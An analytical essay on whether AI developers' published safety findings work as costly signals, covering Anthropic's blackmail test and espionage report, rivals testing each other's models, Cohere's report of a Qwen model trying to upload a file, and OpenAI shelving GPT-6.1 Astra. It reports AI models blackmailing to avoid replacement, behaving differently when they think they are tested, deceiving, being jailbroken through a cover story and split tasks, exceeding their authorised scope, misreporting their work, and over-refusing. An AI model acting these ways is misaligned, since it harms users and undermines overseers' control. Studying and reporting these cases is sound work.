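Employees seldom leak internal test results, but Anthropic has sometimes published its own. In 2025 it reported that one of its models had resorted to blackmail in a test, and that hackers had used its tools to spy on companies and governments. In November 2026 it announced that it had postponed training its next model. Anthropic may have made these announcements out of conscience, but it could also expect customers, recruits and officials to conclude that it is more careful than its rivals. Economists call such an act a costly signal, which shows good faith only if a careless company would lose too much by imitating it.

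### When candour proves something

Michael Spence set out the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying is easier for able people, a degree may be worth the effort only for them. Employers then learn something about an applicant's ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose that publishing bad results costs a careful developer $50 million and a careless one $250 million, and that a reputation for care is worth $100 million. Only the careful developer gains by publishing, so publishing is a reliable sign of care. If the reputation were worth $300 million, the careless developer would publish too, and outsiders could no longer tell the two apart by whether they publish. A bigger reward for candour (B in the disclosure rule) leads developers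 to publish more evidence but can make publishing a less reliable sign of care.

Publishing test failures should normally hurt a careless developer more than a careful one, because the careless developer has worse findings and fewer fixes to report. It would also have to pay for the tests first. But any developer can build an artificial test that produces a dramatic result, and publishing that result has little downside.

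### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one group of tests, Anthropic made the model an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, Claude threatened in 84% of runs to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

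Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When given more options, Claude strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic wrote that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It also wrote that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

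Headlines focused on the blackmail. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also reported that Anthropic had rated the model Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, a first for the company. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included the caveat that the model had been given only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Fortune (2025) also reported that early versions of the model had complied with dangerous requests.

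A careless company could have published the blackmail result with little harm to its reputation, because the engineer was fictional, no customer was at risk, and a model that finds leverage in somebody's emails sounds clever. Other parts of the system card are better evidence of good faith. Anthropic admitted that early versions readily took actions such as planning terrorist attacks when prompted, and that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. Apollo Research, an outside tester hired by Anthropic, found that an early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice and disclosed that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, only from similar tests of its own. A training mistake and an outsider's advice not to deploy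 make a company look bad, and a company with a worse record would have had more to lose by admitting them.

### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described real misuse. According to the company, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into tasks that looked harmless in isolation. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

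Anthropic said it had detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities. It published the case about two months after detecting the operation. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented data, such as login details that did not work.

Several security researchers were unconvinced by the report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who asked why attackers got such good help when ordinary users got obstruction and hallucinations. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. The Stack points out that the security company Volexity had included such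 indicators a month earlier in its report on another AI-using group with suspected Chinese links.

Tentler's doubt is less convincing now. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into outside systems without anyone telling them to, so an attack carried out mostly by AI is now plausible. Those break-ins do not confirm the 80–90% figure, which outsiders still cannot check. Beaumont's objection remains more convincing, because a report without indicators gives defenders little to act on.

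The report is mixed as a signal. Anthropic admitted that a simple cover story had defeated Claude's training, and a developer with no team monitoring for misuse would have had no such case to report. But Anthropic also used the report to promote Claude, arguing that the same abilities make it crucial for cyber defence. The practice also didn't set Anthropic apart from its main rival, OpenAI, which had published its own misuse report the month before. Anthropic has kept publishing such reports, and the one from September 2026 covers 37 numbered threat groups.

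### The training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that he might extend the delay in January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic therefore announced a precaution but disclosed little new evidence of danger.

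He did give some figures. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic had held back some model launches and the full internal deployment of one advanced model.

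Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed what appears to be the same delay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This makes the claim more credible, because buyers can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blogger accepts for this reason that Anthropic did postpone something, but objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

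| Measure | Evidence available to outsiders | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moved from November to January | Earlier disclosure in the prospectus | At least six weeks on the next model, though smaller-scale research continues (UA.News) |
| More than 100 additional staff moved | Amodei's statement | Lost work on new models, including by senior technical leaders (Mathur) |
| More than 18,000 security issues fixed | Amodei's statement | Staff time |
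| A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next | Amodei's statement; no announced outside check (Tech Trenches) | Two weeks per model, with safety research exempt |

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gives up half of it. Nobody has published the cost in dollars, and Anthropic kept releasing current products on schedule. Tech Trenches notes that it had released two new models on November 9.

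The shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, so investors did not treat the delay as a loss. Based on the company's value at its offer price, the rise added roughly $260 billion. If investors always rewarded a six-week delay this much, every developer would announce one, and a delay would not be evidence that a developer is careful.

Investors probably had other reasons to buy as well. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Nolan reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company has not confirmed and some experts doubted. The share price shows at most that news of the delay did not frighten investors away.

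Anthropic gave up more in an earlier decision that drew less attention. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A company that cared only about sales would have found a four-month delay much harder to copy than a six-week one.

### Has candour paid?

The best evidence of a reward is about hiring. In a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this but objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to tell it what it hopes to hear. The 2025 retention figures are no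 firmer evidence, since they do not show why people stayed.

Sales are harder to interpret. Anthropic has grown quickly while publishing alarming results, but this does not show that the results attracted customers, since Claude is also popular with programmers. Surveys of public trust have the same problem unless they compare people who have read about the blackmail test with similar people who have not.

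Rankings reward Anthropic less consistently than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranked it first in the 2026 AI Safety Index, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that no company earned more than a C+. The institute grades companies on public data and information they provide, so a developer can gain directly by publishing more.

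Anthropic is unusually open about how its models misbehave, but not about how it builds them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, from the data and computing power behind a model to its effects on society. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. AI Cat News' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts IBM first with 95 points, xAI and Midjourney last with 14, and Anthropic in the middle group. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team had to prepare Anthropic's report.

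The people who care most about AI risk have not reliably rewarded Anthropic either. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared the company unsafe days before its stock-market debut, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. They objected to its use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic has published figures on how much its models contribute to that work, giving these critics material to use against it.

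### Did rivals copy or retreat?

OpenAI has copied some of Anthropic's commitments. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that OpenAI soon made the same promise. Thezvi welcomed both promises but thinks neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, because each also wants to protect its intellectual property. On the day Amodei announced the four-month delay, OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence. Tech Trenches notes that the call contained no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A rival can copy a promise or a statement of concern much more easily than it can copy a four-month delay.

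Other companies became less open. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score on the transparency index fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 late. Both models came out before the blackmail test, so the press coverage of Claude cannot have caused these lapses. But Anthropic had already been publishing detailed system cards for several years, and that evidently had not pushed Meta or Google to do better.

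### Fear as marketing

A warning that a product is dangerously powerful is also a claim that it is powerful. The blog Tech Trenches traces such advertising back to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 as too dangerous and Amodei led the research team that had built it. The blog also lists 2026 warnings that came close to a product launch or financing event. Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself* three days after its confidential filing to sell shares, and Amodei's first essay on pacing came ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

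The blogger concedes that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate, and the dates are weaker evidence than they look. Between September 12 and November 30, Anthropic released models on two days, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 69 were within eleven days of one of these four events, so a warning published on a random date would probably have been close to one too.

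Critics also say Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the espionage report by accusing the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". Meta was releasing such models at the time, so LeCun had his own interest in the matter. Tech Trenches argues that mandatory testing, resident evaluators and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be affordable for a company that had just raised $81 billion, but much harder on a smaller developer trying to catch up.

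The blogger also contrasts Amodei's essay with a draft bill Anthropic promoted privately in Congress until the draft leaked in October. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said those rules included parts of SB 53, a law Anthropic had endorsed.

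Anthropic said within days that it would revise the language on state rules. Amodei went further in his essay, writing that federal law should mostly leave states free to be stricter and that complying with it should not protect developers from liability. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask to stay open to lawsuits. But the essay did not name a bill, and the leaked draft is better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were requesting.

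Selective disclosure is the most serious of the charges, because it applies even if every published statement is true. Milgrom's salesman, whose buyer could absorb only a few facts, reported the most favourable ones. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and found the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. Even a company that sincerely publishes bad news leaves out what it has not noticed, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins.

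However, thezvi, who is often harsh about Anthropic, says that its risk reports frequently contain things that are embarrassing, alarming or both. A company that published only dangers that flattered it would not have mentioned the missing dataset. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a warning, but it doesn't prove the warning false. The break-ins of 2026 confirmed that AI agents can attack real organisations, which Anthropic had warned about while critics were calling the espionage report a stunt.

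Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is harder to defend. The company had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

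The old pledge was a useful signal because a careless company would expect to have to pause often, and would look bad when it failed to. By withdrawing it as competition grew, Anthropic gave outsiders a reason to discount its other promises. It argued that a careful developer that stops alone may just let less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic did delay in November without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but it chose this delay freely and can choose differently next time.

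### A reputation that developers share

Anthropic often says that its rivals have the same problems. After the blackmail test, one of its safety researchers, Aengus Lynch, wrote "It's not just Claude" and said the company saw blackmail across all frontier models. In the espionage report, Anthropic said the case probably reflected how other frontier models behave. Amodei called the 18,000 security issues representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. These statements may well be accurate, but they also protect Anthropic, because a customer who thinks every model can blackmail has less reason to switch suppliers.

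Such news can hurt companies that disclosed nothing. In the earlier example, with D at $200 million and S at $300 million, the threshold for disclosure was a 40% chance of exposure. Suppose the public blames four developers equally. The one that publishes then loses only $50 million, and its threshold falls to 14%. But its three rivals lose a total of $150 million without any say in the decision. They gain by disputing the finding, or by using a trade association or a shared customer to persuade the developer to keep quiet.

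Shared blame also reduces the reward for candour, because someone who concludes that all AI is dangerous will not pay extra for the company that said so first. Anthropic therefore gains most from news that makes people worry about AI in general but trust Anthropic. That gives it a reason to describe the danger as common to the industry and the precautions as its own.

The chemical industry had a similar problem after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one American chemical company also lowered the share prices of others. The effect weakened after the industry set up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care. But an earlier study by King and Michael Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that the programme's members were improving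 their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme had no outside checks or penalties at the time, so companies with poor records could join and benefit from its reputation.

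## Rivals testing and criticising each other's models

Competitors can test a developer's released models even if the developer stays quiet about them. They have the same access as any customer, and they employ many of the people best able to make a model misbehave. They also have a motive that academics and regulators lack, because customers who believe a damaging finding may switch supplier. Rival testing therefore raises q, the chance of exposure.

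The same motive makes the findings suspect, as it does in drug trials. Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). In 90% of the trials that a drug company had paid for, the reported outcome favoured that company's drug. They identified possible sources of bias, including the doses, the choice of patients and the wording of the results. AI developers have similar freedom when they choose prompts and scoring rules for a rival's model.

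### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange of 2025

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, so the other could see how the model behaved without them. Both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange the first of its kind.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. They judged the two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs or biological weapons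 or plan terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree, and all of them, including Anthropic's, sometimes tried blackmail in scenarios that gave them a strong incentive.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, and the average was below 25%, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

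Each company reported that the other's models beat its own on something, which breaks the pattern of the drug trials. One reason may be that each knew the other was about to publish too. Accepting the findings also did the companies fairly little harm. OpenAI had released GPT-5 twenty days earlier, and it introduced its report by saying that the new model was much less prone to flattery and invented facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

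The timing was also bad for OpenAI because the Raines had sued over their son's conversations with GPT-4o the day before, and Anthropic was now reporting problems with the same model. The hearsay rule does not stop a plaintiff from using OpenAI's own blog posts against it, but it would make it hard to use Anthropic's report as proof that a model was dangerous. A plaintiff can still use such a report to show that OpenAI had been warned, if the harm came later. A developer that lets a rival test its models therefore finds it harder to claim ignorance.

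The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. On August 1, 2025, before the first results came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

Developers have continued to test rivals' models without the rivals' cooperation. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an automated testing tool, with results for 14 models from several developers. In another study, researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and Thinking Machines generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. Such tests need no special agreement, but the tester may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked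 it.

### Sixteen models in one scenario

Anthropic had compared its models with its rivals' before the exchange. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in the same fictional scenarios. One scenario was a version of the blackmail test from the Claude Opus 4 system card.

| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
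|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The test can't rank the last three models, but it shows that the behaviour was common. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In a version adapted for them, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Adapting a scenario for particular models complicates comparisons between developers, because the models no longer all take the same test.

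Anthropic's model tied for the worst score, which makes the study hard to dismiss as an attack on competitors. But Anthropic had more reason than its rivals to show that other companies' models would also resort to blackmail. It had disclosed Claude's blackmail a month earlier and received bad press for it, and evidence that other models did the same would make Claude look less unusual.

The result is weaker evidence about real use. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case outside a test. They published their code, so a developer that doubted its score could run the scenarios itself.

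### The criticism of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Days earlier, its chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He began his post by writing, "I didn't want to post on Grok safety since I work at a competitor", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Fortune (2025) quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the missing report "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices.

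Their employers' interest in the matter made little difference, because anyone could check that xAI had published no report. It was harder to tell whether xAI had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time.

The critics' own employers were also open to criticism. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI*, Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices, but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented what they found.

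xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the release. The criticism may have helped, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice in the meantime, and that chapter requires documentation. The company said it had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, without showing how well they worked.

Any improvement at xAI was modest. The company fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ranking and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, made more detailed allegations about how the company treated safety eleven months after the rivals' posts. Barak and Marks could see that a document was missing, but only an insider could describe the arguments over testing.

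### Cohere's claim about Alibaba's Qwen

Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells AI models to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data. It competes with Alibaba's Qwen models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. On October 26, 2026, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Cohere announced that a Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.

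*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test. Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

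To find the trigger, Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and let the model finish it, a method called prefilling.

| Test | Behaviour | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No prefilling | Tried to upload a file | Fewer than 1 call in 100,000 |
| Start of the command supplied | Tried to reach the address where cloud servers fetch their access keys | 23–36% of completions |
| Option to save a download added | Wrote a web address | 92%, up from 4% |
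| Option to save a download added | Named a server on Cohere's watchlist | 23%, up from 0.5% |

The large percentages all come from prefilled tests. Critics objected that prefilling steers a model towards the behaviour and does not measure how often it happens naturally. They are right about the percentages, but Cohere says the original upload attempt involved no prefilling.

Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. But if that projection is based on a single attempt in 100,000 calls, the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 560 a week.

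The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought Alibaba's training was a likelier cause than spying. They reasoned that Alibaba probably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if those routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Even an accidental habit could expose a customer's data.

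Cohere stood to gain a lot if people believed its claim. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes that the post also promoted Cohere's own models and came from its new cybersecurity business. A week earlier, the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Cohere asked governments to say whether such restrictions also cover Chinese models running on their own machines. Cohere also published quickly. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* dates the test to the Friday three days before publication.

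CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that Alibaba was not available for comment outside business hours, and the company does not appear to have answered since. A month later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026), its Qwen team denied losing a senior researcher and said it would sue the online publisher behind the rumour. Alibaba's silence about Cohere could mean that it had no good answer, or that it did not want to revive the story.

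### Musk's suit against OpenAI

A rival with a legal claim can use discovery to obtain internal records that no outside test would reveal. Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. Most of what came out was about money and control of OpenAI.

Some of it did bear on safety. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's board that accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had excused a new model from review by its safety board. Keach Hagey had already described that 2023 episode in her book *The Optimist* (2025), so the trial mainly added testimony under oath.

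This evidence is about how OpenAI's leaders treated a safety check, not about a test result or an incident. Discovery is limited to material relevant to the claims in a case, and Musk's claims were about a charity's purpose. A rival that wanted a developer's incident logs would need a case to which those logs were relevant.

### What rivals can't see, and why they hold back

Rivals can test only what they can access. They had no access to the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, or to the internal alarms that came before it. Even for released models, a developer can set the terms of access. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, and large-scale testing can look like an attempt to do that.

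Anthropic has reason to be suspicious of heavy use by rivals. In June 2026 it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen team had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is about 1,150 exchanges per account. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls, as many as 260 of those accounts made. Anthropic could hardly tell such a test from copying unless the tester identified itself, and then Anthropic could refuse to allow the test.

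Cohere avoided this problem because Qwen is open-weight. Rivals can examine open models freely, so published findings will tend to make open models look worse than closed models, which outsiders can't test as thoroughly.

Legal risk also discourages rivals from criticising each other's models. Canadian trademark law forbids false or misleading statements that tend to discredit a competitor's products, and American law lets a company sue over false claims in a competitor's advertising. Careful research is safer. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a US appeals court rejected a drug maker's suit over a journal article sponsored by a competitor, because the court treated conclusions on an unsettled scientific question much like opinions. A rival therefore has good reason to publish its data and admit what it does not know, as Cohere did when it declined to say whether Alibaba had planted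 the behaviour.

Fear of retaliation may deter developers more than fear of a lawsuit. Suppose a developer could win $60 million in business by exposing a flaw in a rival's model, but the rival might respond by exposing a similar flaw that would cost the developer $100 million. The developer would expect to gain only if it thought the chance of retaliation was below 60%. The developer may also lose customers who conclude from the rival's flaw that no company's models are safe.

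Companies with similar failures can therefore keep quiet about each other without agreeing to. Such restraint is hard to prove, but Barak's reluctance to post about a competitor is consistent with it. He and Marks criticised xAI for something their own employers usually did better. Anthropic, Google and Meta were badly placed to criticise OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because they had had break-ins of their own. Criticism from rivals is likely to expose faults that distinguish one company from another and miss many that they all share.

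### What independent replication changes

In the earlier example, a successful denial raised the threshold for disclosure from a 40% chance of exposure to 80%. A denial works best when the only evidence is a competitor's word. If a neutral laboratory can rerun the test and get the same result, fewer people believe the denial and the threshold falls back towards 40%. Developers that expect rivals to publish reproducible findings have more reason to disclose first.

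Cohere's case is a partial example of this. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere published the raw records of its tests and a script for reproducing them. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic who read the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence of a planted backdoor or deliberate concealment. That moved the argument from whether Cohere was telling the truth to what its results meant. But nobody independent appears to have published a rerun of the tests, which could establish how often the model behaves this way. Only Alibaba can search the model's training data for the cause.

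Computer security has a longer record of rivals testing each other. Google's Project Zero, a team set up in 2014, looks for flaws in widely used software, including products from Apple, Microsoft and Google itself. It reports each flaw privately to the maker and normally publishes the details after 90 days if the maker has not fixed it. By the team's count, makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

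A fixed deadline would suit AI less well than software, because a developer may not know how to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model without retraining it. The deadline would still stop a rival from timing its findings to spoil a competitor's launch, and give the developer a chance to reproduce the problem before customers heard about it. Project Zero also publishes flaws in Google's own products under the same rules, which makes it harder for Apple or Microsoft to dismiss its findings as an attack by a competitor.

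## GPT-6.1 Astra: a danger that is also a defect for customers

Customers use a developer's models far more than any rival does, and they suffer the consequences of many of the models' mistakes. If a dangerous behaviour also makes the product worse, the developer has a commercial reason to deal with it. OpenAI faced such a case with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model.

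### What OpenAI found and what it published

The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, with comments from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what work it had done. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes gave a false account of its actions.

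Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains the problem with scope. The model could carry on with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was also less prone to "laziness", giving up on fewer tasks before finishing them. These changes may be connected, because training that rewards a model for finishing can also reward it for ignoring a limit that would stop it. OpenAI has not said this was the cause, but Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

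OpenAI published very little else. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which it does not name. OpenAI is not known to have released the scores or any examples. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, and SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only then. A model shelved for failing its safety tests may therefore never get a public report.

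The admission was fairly low-risk for OpenAI, because the model had no customers who could sue and the company could describe the problem as ordinary quality control. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the decision as a publicity stunt, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. He credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it alone. Fear of losing customers is only one possible motive. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models, and on the day the news came out, Florida asked a court to restrict the company's work.

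OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to find the cause of the problems, train the model further by rewarding the right behaviour, and use the same base for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

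The new model still had a related fault. According to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because that model misreported its work. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so buyers can't tell from it how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved model, or whether the company had simply accepted a fault that it could now describe in a system card.

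### Why a business would object to the same behaviour

Companies may give an agent access to email, customer records and payment systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company tested the model in realistic workplace settings for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and attempts to get around controls. All of these would worry a finance director. They also worry safety researchers, because people would struggle to control a more capable agent that exceeded its permissions and gave a false account of what it had done.

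The cost to a business can be large even if each failure is small. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month and saves $10 on each, or $100,000. If the agent falsely reports success on one task in 200, and each false report costs $1,000 to fix, the company loses $50,000, half its savings. If the rate is one in 100, it saves nothing. Paying staff $6 per task to check everything would cost $60,000. A failure costs much less when the agent reports that it is stuck, because an employee can take over immediately.

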